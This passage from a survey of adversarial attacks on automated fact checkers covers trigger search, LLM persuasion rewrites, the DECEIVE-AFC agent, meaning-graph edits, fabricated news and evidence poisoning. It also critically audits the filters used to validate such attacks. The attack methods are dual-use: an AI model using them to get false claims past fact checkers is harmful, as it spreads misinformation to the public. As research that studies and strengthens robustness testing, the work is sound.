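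The experiment also tested only one model, the one whose gradients guided the search. Triggers can carry over to other models. In the SNLI tests, "nobody" reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.88% to 0.50% in a model not used in the search. But those triggers were single words placed in front of a sentence, and the models were all trained on the same dataset. Whether the generated claims would mislead other fact checkers is unknown, so the attack's potency cannot be compared with that of the contest entries, which the organisers ran on eight systems.

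### Two figures that remain unclear

Atanasova and colleagues report that the target did 38.4% worse on claims from the first set of triggers and 23.8% worse on those found with the similarity term. The first figure fits the published scores, which fall from 86.6% to 53.4%, a relative drop of about 38%. The second doesn't fit, because a fall from 86.6% to 63.5% is a relative drop of 26.7%, or 23.1 percentage points. The conference version and the reprint in co-author Dustin Wright's thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), both repeat the 23.8%. The score of 63.5% is safer to cite because it is the average of the three scores listed for the individual labels.

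The other unclear passage compares the generated claims with claims from the FEVER 2.0 contest. It gives F1 scores of 60.0% and 64.4%, "respectively", which would make 60.0% the score on the generated claims. But according to the next sentence, the contest claims caused the larger drop, so 60.0% would be the score on the contest claims. Neither number matches the scores of 53.4% and 63.5% reported for the two generated sets, and the conference version contains the same contradiction.

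On either reading, the two kinds of claim were about equally hard for this model. That is a good result for a program, since people had written or checked many of the contest claims. However, the comparison covers only the inference step, and the contest claims were hard partly because the evidence had to be found.

### Making triggers less conspicuous

Later work has tried to make triggers look natural. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that mislead classifiers but look natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) pursues the same aim for sentiment analysis, on the grounds that simple checks can detect strings like "zoning tapping fiennes". Natural wording makes an attack harder to spot, but a natural trigger can still change the correct label of a factual claim. For example, putting "It is not true that" before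 a claim reverses its meaning.

softlab-unimore's *FactFlip* keeps the two stages of Atanasova and colleagues' method but replaces the tools. It finds trigger words from the target's output scores, without gradients or training data. A large language model then works the words into existing claims, and a verification step checks that the new claims are still valid.

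## Generating claims with large language models

Atanasova and colleagues needed specially trained copies of GPT-2 and access to the target model's gradients. Researchers who use a language model that follows instructions need neither. They describe the change in words, and the model rewrites the claim.

Rewording claims in casual language has become much easier. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Byeongchang Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a model on dialogue data to put FEVER claims into everyday language, which reduced one retriever's recall from 90% to 72.2%. By 2026, researchers could get the same kind of rewording by giving a general model a short instruction, and they used it only as a baseline for stronger attacks.

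The new models write fluently, so they avoid most of the broken grammar that spoiled the automatic paraphrases of 2019. They can also make changes that no list of word replacements could express, such as making a claim vaguer. But a model may change the facts even when prompted to keep them, so the main problem is still making sure that each claim has the right label.

### Rewriting claims with persuasion techniques

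In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (January 2026), Leite and colleagues used a published list of 23 persuasion techniques, including slogans, appeals to authority and deliberately vague wording. They had the small open model Qwen2.5-7B rewrite claims using each technique, giving it a definition, two examples and an instruction to leave the facts unchanged. The true and false claims came from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a later dataset with longer claims and evidence that includes tables. They left out claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO.

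The model often failed to preserve the facts. A trained annotator checked 690 rewrites, 30 per technique, against the evidence without seeing the original claims. Only 73% still had their original label, and among appeals to fear only 2 out of 30 did. Leite and colleagues dropped the eight techniques that kept the label in 80% of cases or fewer. Among the sampled rewrites from the other 15 techniques, 90.2% kept it. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because they kept name-calling, with 25 valid rewrites out of 30, but dropped appeals to urgency, with 24.

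They then tested all 15 techniques on 14,055 claims, for a total of about 211,000 rewrites. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the fact checker also received the right evidence. Qwen wrote the neutral paraphrases too. The last column shows results for an attacker who can query the fact checker and picks the most damaging of the 15 rewrites for each claim.

| Fact checker and dataset | Original | Neutral paraphrase | Synonyms | Random technique | Worst of 15 |
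|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 94.3 | 91.2 | 84.5 | 76.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, FEVER | 90.3 | 86.7 | 81.5 | 76.1 | 12.7 |
| Mistral 7B, FEVER | 91.4 | 87.6 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 15.0 |
| RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | 89.4 | 88.2 | 85.7 | 72.6 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, FEVEROUS | 85.0 | 83.8 | 82.1 | 76.5 | 35.4 |
| Mistral 7B, FEVEROUS | 88.6 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 76.5 | 21.6 |

Neutral paraphrasing did little harm, so the damage comes from the strategy and not from machine rewriting as such.

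Invalid rewrites don't fully account for the higher failure rate with a random technique. RoBERTa failed on 23.6% of the FEVER rewrites, compared with 5.7% of the original claims. About 9.8% of the rewrites were invalid. Even if RoBERTa failed on all of those, its failures on valid rewrites would still amount to 13.8% of all rewrites.

The worst-of-15 result is much less reliable, because an attacker who picks the most damaging rewrite will tend to pick invalid ones. If invalid rewrites were spread at random, about 79% of claims would have at least one invalid rewrite among their 15. The annotator checked a random sample of rewrites rather than the ones this attacker chose, so the share of valid examples used for the last column is unknown.

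Most of the new errors were on true claims. Given the evidence, RoBERTa wrongly rejected 39.2% of the true FEVER claims it had previously accepted, but wrongly accepted only 7.0% of the false ones it had previously rejected. Some of those rejections are defensible. One technique adds that "everyone is celebrating" the fact, but the evidence doesn't mention any celebration. The annotator judged only the central fact, but under FEVER's strict guidelines the whole claim would be labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, which the fact checkers could not give as an answer.

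Someone spreading misinformation wants false claims accepted, and their success depends heavily on the technique. RoBERTa accepted 38% of false FEVER claims after vague rewording and 25% after repetition, but at most 4% after attacks on someone's reputation or attempts to change the subject. Vague wording works by removing the details that the evidence contradicts, which has little to do with persuasion. It also makes relevant pages harder to find, reducing their share in a keyword search's top five results by 53 percentage points on FEVER.

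Vague rewrites can also omit the name of their subject. In one printed example, "the species" replaces "the Malaysian plover". The annotator could identify the bird from the evidence, but a search program has only the claim to work from.

Another example printed as a success comes from a labelling error in FEVER. The dataset marks as false the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record, but the evidence describes the album in exactly those words. The fact checker correctly accepted the rewritten claim.

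The choice of generator made little difference. On FEVEROUS, RoBERTa scored 72.7% on rewrites by Llama 3 8B and 72.6% on those by Qwen. But none of the models in the study has more than about 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### An agent that chooses its own strategy

Leite and colleagues applied each technique once to each claim. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead built an agent that tries a strategy, then uses the result to choose its next step. The agent targets fact checkers that search the web.

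The researchers described ten strategies. Some make the right pages harder to find, some make the claim harder to reason about, and some turn a single fact into a chain of facts to be looked up one by one. GPT-4o rewrites the claim, and a stand-in fact checker with web search gives a verdict and an explanation. Another component compares these with the results for the original claim, and a planner decides whether to refine the rewrite, change strategy or stop. The loop runs for at most ten rounds and uses only the stand-in's answers, not its internals.

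Two models check each rewrite during the search. One scores its similarity to the original, which must be at least 0.85. The other, an NLI model, must predict that the rewrite and the original entail each other. The final evaluation requires only a similarity of 0.7 and that the NLI model predict no contradiction. People read the rewrites that pass only this looser test. If a claim has no acceptable rewrite, the original stays in the test set, so rewrites that fail the checks can't inflate the result.

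The test set had 1,642 claims from MOCHEG, a collection of real-world claims. The stand-in's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 57.4%. The same rewrites lowered the accuracy of three other systems not used in the search. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with the most damaging of four character-level edits for comparison.

| Target system | Original claims | Character-level edit | DECEIVE-AFC |
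|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5 | 69.1 | 61.9 |
| LEMMA | 66.1 | 55.2 | 51.1 |
| DEFAME | 78.7 | 70.6 | 53.7 |

Guessing would score about 50%, so LEMMA and DEFAME were left with almost no ability to tell true claims from false ones.

Ou and colleagues also ran the search without the validity check and applied it only at the end. The share of verdicts that flipped hardly changed, from 42.1% with the check to 43.3% without it, but the share that flipped and passed the final evaluation fell from 36.6% to 23.1%. Checking during the search therefore raised the share of flips that passed from about 53% to about 87%.

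However, the 87% doesn't measure how many rewrites are correct. The same two models guide the search and judge its results, so the agent can learn to satisfy them without preserving the meaning. Human reviewers saw only the borderline rewrites, and Ou and colleagues don't report how many the reviewers read or rejected.

Some of the strategies are also poorly suited to the checks. One is to add true but irrelevant statements to the claim. The original doesn't entail the additions, so these rewrites should fail the strict test and could pass only the looser one. An NLI model given only the original claim also has no basis for rejecting a false addition by GPT-4o. Another strategy presents the claim as speculation, which may weaken it, and *AtomEval* found that weakened claims inflate success rates.

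Ou and colleagues note that the stand-in often finds a published fact-check containing the claim and its verdict, which partly explains its high initial score. A rewrite may therefore succeed by keeping the search from finding that fact-check. Such a success would reveal a weakness in a system that relies on search, but it wouldn't show that the system misreads evidence.

### Editing a claim's meaning graph

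An instruction such as "make this vaguer" doesn't limit what the model can change. In *AdvERSEM*, Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) tried to control the change by editing the claim's Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of its meaning with concepts as nodes and their roles as labelled links. "Peter Yates directed Bullitt" and "Bullitt was directed by Peter Yates" have the same graph, in which a node for directing links to Yates as the director and to *Bullitt* as the thing directed.

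GPT-4o converts the claim c into a graph, applies an edit a, and writes the result as a new sentence:

$$\tilde{c} = \mathrm{Verbalize}\big(\mathrm{Manipulate}(\mathrm{Parse}(c),\, a)\big)$$

An edit might attach a related event, add a negation or introduce doubt. As with hand-written rules, the researcher knows which kind of change each claim contains and can see which kinds a fact checker misses. Unlike those rules, an edit doesn't require the claim to contain a particular phrase.

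Dhole and colleagues designed 17 edits, read examples of the output and kept ten that they considered certain to preserve or flip the label as intended. GPT-4o then compared each new claim with the original. The two had to contradict each other if the label was meant to flip, but not if it was meant to stay the same.

The check worked far better on claims meant to keep their label than on claims meant to flip it. Human annotators agreed with the automatic label for 23 of 24 claims in the first group, but only 13 of 33 in the second. The samples are small, but the 95% Wilson intervals (80% to 99% and 25% to 56%) do not overlap.

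Part of the problem is that two claims can contradict each other and both be false, so an edited claim that contradicts a false original isn't necessarily true. The "never born" rule was faulty for the same reason.

Expressions of doubt cause another problem. In one printed example, a claim about a screenwriter's date of birth becomes a claim that the public doubts that date. Evidence about when he was born doesn't show whether the public doubts it, but the study used only the labels SUPPORTS and REFUTES.

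The filter may even favour such cases. On the FEVER 2.0 training claims, it passed 63% of the doubt edits meant to flip the label, but only about a tenth of the claims that received a new negation. Negating a claim is normally the surest way to contradict it, so either GPT-4o often failed to add the negation properly or the filter rejected good examples.

Because agreement was so low, Dhole and colleagues made their test set partly by hand. They applied the edits to 20 claims from the FEVER 2.0 contest and corrected the results to get 200 claims. GPT-4o, now acting as the fact checker, was right on about 89% of the claims that kept their label and 57% of those whose label flipped. It had also been worst at labelling the second kind, so it is a poor choice for checking the labels of examples that would expose this weakness. The researchers also used the automatically filtered claims as training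 data.

### Turning true news into false news

The label is easier to establish if every original is true and every rewrite is meant to be false. In *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024) took 431 NBC News stories from March 2024 and had GPT-4o introduce believable errors. They treated NBC as reliable, so they counted a version that contradicts the original as false.

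The program runs for six rounds and produces eight candidates in each. GPT-4o votes ten times on whether each candidate contradicts the true story, and a candidate needs at least nine yes votes. It must also keep more than 60% of the original's words. A detector then retrieves related news and rates the remaining candidates for plausibility. The program keeps the most plausible one and passes the detector's explanation to the generator for the next round.

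One story was about low turnout in an Iranian parliamentary election. GPT-4o first moved the election to Saudi Arabia, and the detector's explanation cited the country's lack of an elected parliament. By the fifth round the story was back in Iran, with the wrong day and a wrong cause for earlier protests, and its plausibility score had risen from about 2 to 9 out of 10. The detector's explanation still identified the day as wrong. The score came from a separate request to rate the story's plausibility, which is not quite the same as its truth.

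Chen and colleagues scored the detector by ROC-AUC, the chance that it rates a random true story above a random false one. Guessing gives 50%. The GPT-4o detector's score fell from 82.4% on the first round of rewrites to 64.9% on the last when it used retrieved news articles, and from 93.1% to 86.1% when it used Google results, which the generator had not trained against. The explanations helped the attack most when they drew on retrieved news. After six rounds, explanations from a detector without retrieval had lowered the score only to 71.4%.

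The researchers then read all 431 final pairs and removed 29 in which the rewrite didn't contradict the original. In samples of 100 pairs from the first and last rounds, about 7% had this fault each time, so optimising against the detector did not noticeably increase the rate of invalid pairs. People with access to Google judged 99% of a sample of 100 final stories correctly, which is good evidence that the right answers were clear. But the false stories averaged 53 words and the true ones 41, so a detector trained on this dataset could learn to use length as a clue.

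*RADAR* (2026) also rewrites real news using a detector's feedback, with the aim of improving detection.

### Where these attacks fit among older ones

Liu and colleagues sort attacks on fact checkers by whether they disrupt retrieval or the verdict, and by the size of the edit, from single characters to whole articles. Of the 53 attacks in their survey, 38 change the claim, 13 change the evidence and two create new claim-evidence pairs. Among the attacks on claims, 22 edit characters or words and 16 write whole sentences.

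The hand-written rules, the GPT-2 drafts, the trigger claims and the game in which people fooled one another all belong to the sentence-writing group, and the persuasion rewrites and DECEIVE-AFC would too. The scheme helps find a system's weak points, but it groups claims that a person wrote and checked with claims that nobody has read. Liu and colleagues considered sorting by how automated a method is or by whether it preserves meaning, but found that studies report these too inconsistently. They also note that there is no shared benchmark, so success rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

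Attacks on the evidence alter the text that the fact checker consults and leave the claim unchanged. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, had a language model write ten false articles for each claim and added them to the Wikipedia collection. On refuted and unverifiable FEVER claims, one system's accuracy fell from 73% to 29%, and a single fabricated sentence among the retrieved evidence reduced it to 35%. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2023), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, distinguish planting false evidence from camouflaging real evidence. Paraphrases that left out the relevant details reduced accuracy on supported claims from 89% to 51%. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) used a language model to write evidence meant to flip the verdict. Abdelnabi and Fritz don't require the original label to remain correct,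 and often it can't, because NOT ENOUGH INFO is the right answer once the decisive sentence is gone. These attacks measure how far a system depends on trustworthy sources, so their success rates aren't comparable with those of attacks on claims.

### The jobs left to people

In all four studies of rewritten text, a model did the writing, but people chose the strategies or limits and read at least some of the results.

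| Study | What people decided | Automatic check | What people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leite and colleagues | Which techniques to try; the 80% cutoff | None for meaning | 690 rewrites |
| Ou and colleagues | Ten strategies; similarity thresholds; ten rounds | Similarity and NLI models | Borderline rewrites |
| Dhole and colleagues | 17 edits, of which they kept ten | GPT-4o compares the two claims | 57 automatic labels; all 200 test claims |
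| Chen and colleagues | The news source; voting and editing limits | Ten GPT-4o votes | All 431 final pairs |

Reading a sample takes little work; Leite and colleagues needed one human judgement for roughly every 300 rewrites. But such a sample gives only an average, which no longer applies once a program picks out the examples that do the most damage. Researchers who select examples this way should sample after the selection, or read every example, as Chen and colleagues did.

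People also have to decide whether a claim still has a clear answer, and none of the four test sets has a label for claims that don't. In the persuasion study, 185 of the 690 sampled rewrites lost their original label. Only 15 switched between true and false, while 170 could no longer be verified from the evidence.

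## Automatic validity checks and what they miss

People can't read a few hundred thousand generated claims, so researchers use programs to reject most of the bad ones. The checks range from counting changed words, which takes almost no computation, to asking a language model whether two sentences mean the same thing. None of them directly tests whether the recorded label is still correct.

### Four constraints on altered text

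*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the requirements for altered text into four constraints and illustrates each with a spoiled version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | No new grammar errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
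| Overlap | Few characters change | "a 5umm3r's day" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't notice an alteration | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Not every attack needs all four. For example, people who download an illegal copy of a document may not mind visible alterations.

The semantics constraint is an indirect check on the label, because a text that keeps its meaning normally keeps its correct answer. But a text can change meaning and still have a correct label. A negated claim is still valid if the attacker flips its label, and a swapped word can spoil the meaning of a film review but leave it just as hostile, so its negative label is still correct.

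### What each check computes

An edit limit rejects a text if too many of its words or characters have changed. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lets word-level attacks change at most 15% of the words. FEVER claims average 9.4 words, so this limit would allow one change in an average-length claim, which can be enough to reverse the label. Dropping "only" from "Lily James has only been on TV" removes one word in seven, or 14%, and makes a false claim true. Replacing 1997 with 1979 in "1997 was the year No Way Out was released" changes one word in nine.

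A grammar checker compares a text with a list of rules, and the researcher decides how many new errors to allow, often none. Both edited claims would pass because they are grammatical. The checkers also miss real errors. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took 1,039 news texts in which the free program LanguageTool had found no mistakes and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported 0.97 errors per text.

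Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text x of n tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Perplexity falls as a language model assigns higher probability to each token given the ones before it, so a low value means fluent text. The researcher limits either the perplexity of the altered text or its increase over the original. Rare names raise perplexity even in good sentences, so limiting the increase is safer. Neither limit catches fluent falsehoods, since replacing the right year with a wrong one leaves a sentence just as fluent.

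Embedding similarity compares the lists of numbers, u and v, that a neural network computes for the two texts:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Attacks often set the minimum at about 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee tested how much this excludes by replacing the words that an attack had changed in news texts with other kinds of words. With up to ten random common words swapped in, the average similarity was still roughly 0.80 or higher. Swapping in antonyms gave similarity scores about as high as swapping in synonyms.

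Sentence encoders give similar results for texts that share most of their words. The two claims about *No Way Out* differ only in the year, but the label depends on the year. Raising the similarity threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a good paraphrase, like the reworded *Bullitt* claim, may change more of the sentence than an added "not" does.

Some attacks measure the similarity between each replaced word and its substitute, using word embeddings adjusted to push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee scored how well this similarity separates true synonyms from other words, on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against synonyms for a different sense of the word, such as "urge" for "recommend" in a film review. It scored 0.433 against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends", so a stricter threshold favours ungrammatical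 word forms over real synonyms.

### Entailment in one direction or both

An NLI model comes closer to what matters, because the label depends on what the evidence entails. The researcher sets a minimum probability, or accepts whichever answer the model finds most likely, and must also choose the direction. Write x for the original claim, x′ for the new one, E for the evidence and ⊨ for "entails". Then:

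$$E \models x \;\text{ and }\; x \models x' \;\Rightarrow\; E \models x'$$

$$E \models \neg x \;\text{ and }\; x' \models x \;\Rightarrow\; E \models \neg x'$$

A SUPPORTS label is safe if the original claim entails the new one. A REFUTES label is safe if the new claim entails the original, because a false claim can have true consequences. For example, "Lily James has only been on TV" entails "Lily James has been on TV", so dropping "only" passes the check for SUPPORTS even though it changes the label. A NOT ENOUGH INFO label needs entailment in both directions. For that label, Thorne and colleagues checked only whether the new claim followed from the old one, so "Shakira is a singer" could get through.

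Some filters, like Ou and colleagues' final check, only rule out contradictions, which is weaker still.

If an NLI model correctly judged that the original and edited sentences entail each other, the original label would still apply, whatever it was. But NLI models make mistakes. Naik and colleagues found in 2018 that these models tended to answer "entailment" when two sentences shared most of their words, as an original and a lightly edited copy always do.

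A large language model can make the comparison instead, answering yes or no based on a description of what counts as equivalent. How strict the check is then depends on the wording of the prompt and, if the researcher asks several times, on the number of yes answers required. The model can consider both directions at once, but its answers also need checking.

### Thresholds that match human judgement

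Morris and colleagues measured how much of an attack's success depends on lax thresholds. They examined Alzantot and colleagues' attack and TextFooler, a faster attack that replaces the most influential words first. People rated how strongly they agreed that the altered text kept its meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Alzantot and colleagues' attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler averaged 3.28, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed.

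They then used human ratings to set new thresholds for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, and set the minimum between the original and altered sentences to 0.98. They also added LanguageTool to check grammar. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Success rate, before (%) | Success rate, after (%) |
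|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp (service reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| MR (short film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI (inference) | – | – | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI (inference) | – | – | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the word threshold. Without it, the rate rose to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar checker raised the rate by less than two points on every dataset, so it rejected few examples that the other filters let through.

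The stricter thresholds still don't guarantee valid examples. An average rating of 4 can include many texts that people rated lower, and the Yelp average is slightly below 4. The ratings also came only from reviews, where a single word matters less than in an inference pair.

Different thresholds can also distort comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had more reported successes than Alzantot and colleagues' earlier attack, but it required a word similarity of only 0.5, while the earlier attack required 0.75. When Morris and colleagues applied the same filters to both search methods, the earlier one succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under loose filters and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones.

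### Audits of word-substitution attacks

Three audits from 2021 to 2023 examined a wider range of attacks. The audits are dated in that the attacks swap single words and target classifiers like BERT, but researchers still use the checks that the audits found inadequate.

Chiang and Lee checked whether the substitutes were synonyms at all in 4,140 news texts altered by PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet. Of the 26,600 replaced words, about 20% got a synonym for the right sense and 75% got a synonym for some other sense. Methods that don't use a dictionary did worse. When BERT filled in a blank where the word had been, its 30 best suggestions contained on average 0.08 synonyms for the right sense and 0.36 for another sense. BERT predicts words that fit the sentence, and "terrible" fits "The film was ___" as well as "great" does.

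These figures are approximate because a program guessed the sense of each word. They also describe changes in meaning, which may leave the correct label unchanged. The target classifier sorted news into four topics, and a clumsy synonym in a football report doesn't change the report's topic.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* to find out whether altered texts keep their labels. Each person read reviews of at most 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks, and judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative. They also judged whether a computer had altered the text and, with the original beside it, rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved. The table shows the results for six of the attacks.

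| Text | Recorded label chosen (%) | Suspected of alteration (%) | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.8 | 21.4 | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| Faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack | 84.2 | 46.5 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 1.70 |

The three attacks at the bottom take their substitutes from a model like BERT. For BAE and CLARE, people chose the recorded label barely more often than they would have by guessing, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that such models rarely suggest synonyms. TextFooler usually preserved the label but little of the meaning, so a low meaning rating doesn't show that a review's label is wrong.

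Across all nine attacks, people disagreed with the recorded label on 28.1% of the altered reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat this as the share whose label changed, but people also disagreed with the recorded label on 11.2% of the originals. The alterations therefore account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

The survey also tested two of the automatic checks. Participants reported grammar errors in 38.9% of the altered reviews, while LanguageTool found them in 17.7%. An edit limit keeps a text looking natural, but in this survey the number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people chose the recorded label, at least up to the attacks' limit of 40% of words.

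Wang and colleagues, the source of the most quoted figure, applied a range of attacks to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They conclude that around 90% of the generated examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators too. But automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before any annotator saw them, either because they did not mislead all three of the models used to build the test or because too many words had changed, neither of which makes an example invalid.

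Five people labelled each remaining example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original label. About 30% to 40% of these examples failed for lack of agreement and another 20% to 30% because people chose a different label, so roughly half or more were rejected. This may overstate the problem for the attacks in general, because when an edit changes the right answer, all three models may give the new answer, and the first filter will then count the example as one that misleads them all.

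This audit included the hand-written FEVER rules. On RTE, a small inference dataset, they changed 6.6% of initially correct answers, while TextFooler changed 75.7%. After filtering, the figures were 2.5% and 8.1%, so TextFooler's rate fell from more than eleven times that of the rules to about three times.

*PromptRobust* (2023), which altered the instructions given to language models instead of the texts they had to judge, reports more favorable results. Five volunteers compared 100 altered instructions with the originals and found at least 85% acceptable for each kind of attack. The researchers had tuned the word-level attacks to preserve meaning, so the result does not show how those attacks perform with their usual settings.

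### Model judges in 2026

Word substitution is still an active field. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, attack systems that reveal only their final answer and allow few queries. Their program swaps in random synonyms until the answer changes, then keeps exchanging words to improve the text. It combines four of the older checks in one score:

$$Q = 0.25\,S + 0.50\,C + 0.15\,G + 0.10\,P$$

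S is the embedding similarity to the original, C the reduction in changed words since the first successful version, G a grammar term from LanguageTool and P a perplexity term. Because the score is a sum, a high value for one term can offset a low value for another. Half the weight goes to the number of changed words, which had no effect on the label in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey. As printed, P rises with perplexity, so the formula would reward less fluent text. The definition is probably missing a minus sign, since the finished texts were more fluent than those of rival attacks.

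Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label each altered text without seeing the original label and report whether it fully understood the text. On short film reviews, LBA changed 90.7% of BERT's correct answers, and GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2% of the altered texts. If only those counted as successes, the success rate would be about 60%. GPT-4o reported fully understanding 38% of the texts. On news, it chose the original topic for 87.4% but reported fully understanding only 15.5%, another case of texts keeping their label while making little sense.

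Ten volunteers labelled altered versions of 50 reviews from each of two datasets. They chose the original label for 70.4% of the short reviews and 90.6% of the long ones, close to GPT-4o's 66.2% and 91.9%, although the attack had more queries in the human test. GPT-4o therefore seems adequate as a judge for estimating an average on this task. But people still disagreed with the recorded label on about three in ten short reviews from the best of the five attacks compared.

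Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use a judge model to filter attacks rather than to measure the final result. They study language models that answer a question from a supplied passage. An attack rewords the question and succeeds if the model's answer is no longer faithful to the passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite checks whether the original and reworded questions entail each other, and only equivalent rewrites count.

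The researchers tested six embedding-similarity thresholds, from 0.75 to 0.99, on an attack that uses the target's gradients to swap words. At 0.75, every question produced an apparent success against the small open model Gemma 3 1B, but the judge rejected 93% of these successes. At 0.99, 80% of questions produced an apparent success, and the judge rejected three quarters of those. (The paper prints a rejection rate of 60%, which is the share of all questions.) The percentages imply only 12 to 15 questions per setting, too few to show which threshold is best. They do show that even a very high threshold lets through many altered questions that fail the judge's check, since the judge rejected at least three quarters of the apparent successes at every setting.

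Two annotators then checked 150 examples. If their answers are right, 11% to 19% of the rewrites the judge accepted were not equivalent. The annotators agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, so part of the disagreement comes from unclear cases.

Some of the successes printed in the paper are doubtful. One original question asks for the total number of shares of common stock on a given date, and the rewrite asks for "the total number per share". Another asks who a finance company's competitors are, and the rewrite asks which companies compete with it and belong to the same industry, but the quoted passage lists kinds of institution and names no companies. In both cases the model replied that it could not answer, and the judge marked the reply as a failure, although in the first case it was a sensible response to a garbled question.

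Such errors matter more when an attack's success rate is low. One attack changed 70.3% of the initially faithful answers of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, when the passages contained deliberately false information. On two other datasets it changed 24% and 25%. If up to 19% of accepted rewrites are invalid and the model failed on all of them, these invalid rewrites could account for most of the changed answers on the two other datasets, but only a minor part of the 70.3%.

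### When the filter shares a weakness

A filter is least reliable on the examples that an attack selects. Morris and colleagues reported that their stricter attack introduced no grammar errors, but they measured this with LanguageTool, which the attack had already used to discard candidates. Chiang and Lee found that the attack's output often contained wrong verb forms, which LanguageTool tends to miss, so the search had found a weakness in the filter as well as weaknesses in the target model.

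Selection causes trouble even if the attack doesn't exploit the filter. Let v be the share of candidates that are valid. The filter accepts a share r of the valid candidates and a share s of the invalid ones. The target is marked wrong on a share e of the accepted valid examples and a share d of the accepted invalid ones. Among the apparent successes, the valid share is

$$\frac{v\,r\,e}{v\,r\,e + (1-v)\,s\,d}$$

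Suppose that 80% of candidates are valid and that the filter accepts 90% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones. Of everything it accepts, 95% is valid. But a good target system might fail only 5% of the valid examples and be marked wrong on 80% of the mislabelled ones, because it gives the correct answer rather than the labelled one. Then only 53% of the examples it appears to fail are valid. If a better target fails only 1% of the valid examples, the share drops to 18%. A filter that was good enough for the classifiers of 2019 may therefore be too weak for testing a much better system.

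The problem is worse if the filter and the target make the same mistakes. If both overlook the "not" in the negated *Bullitt* claim, the claim stays in the test with its old label, and the target's wrong answer is scored as correct. The test then favours systems that resemble the filter.

Sharma and colleagues used Gemini as both the judge and one of the targets. They found no sign that it was lenient towards its own answers, but they checked only its verdicts on faithfulness, not those on whether two questions are equivalent. When judging equivalence, Gemini may misread a question that it also misreads as a target. A different problem arises when GPT-4o labels texts that have already misled it. If it repeats its wrong answer, the score will count the label as changed, and a valid attack will look invalid. Guo and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4o judge only texts written to mislead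 BERT, although they also attacked a GPT-4o model elsewhere in the study.

A filter can share a weakness with the generator. The trigger method, for example, used an NLI model to check claims built around words that the model may have treated as signs of contradiction. In Dhole and colleagues' study, GPT-4o both edits claims and checks the edits, so it may miss errors it introduced. Using a different model for each job reduces this risk, but models trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes.

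Chiang and Lee recommend testing a filter on faulty sentences before relying on it, as they did with the wrong verb forms. For fact checking, a researcher could take claims with known labels, change a year, drop an "only" or add a "not", and count how many of the altered claims the filter accepts with the old label. This gives s for each kind of error, and the only human judgement needed is in choosing edits that are certain to change the label.

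## Checking that a rewritten claim still says the same thing

Similarity scores compare whole sentences, so one wrong year hardly affects them. *AtomEval*, a method that Hongyi Cen and colleagues published in 2026, splits a claim into its separate facts and looks for each one in the rewrite. The method covers one kind of attack on FEVER, in which the attacker takes a false claim that a fact checker correctly rejects and rewords it so that the fact checker stops rejecting it. The evidence stays the same.

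### From a claim to its atoms

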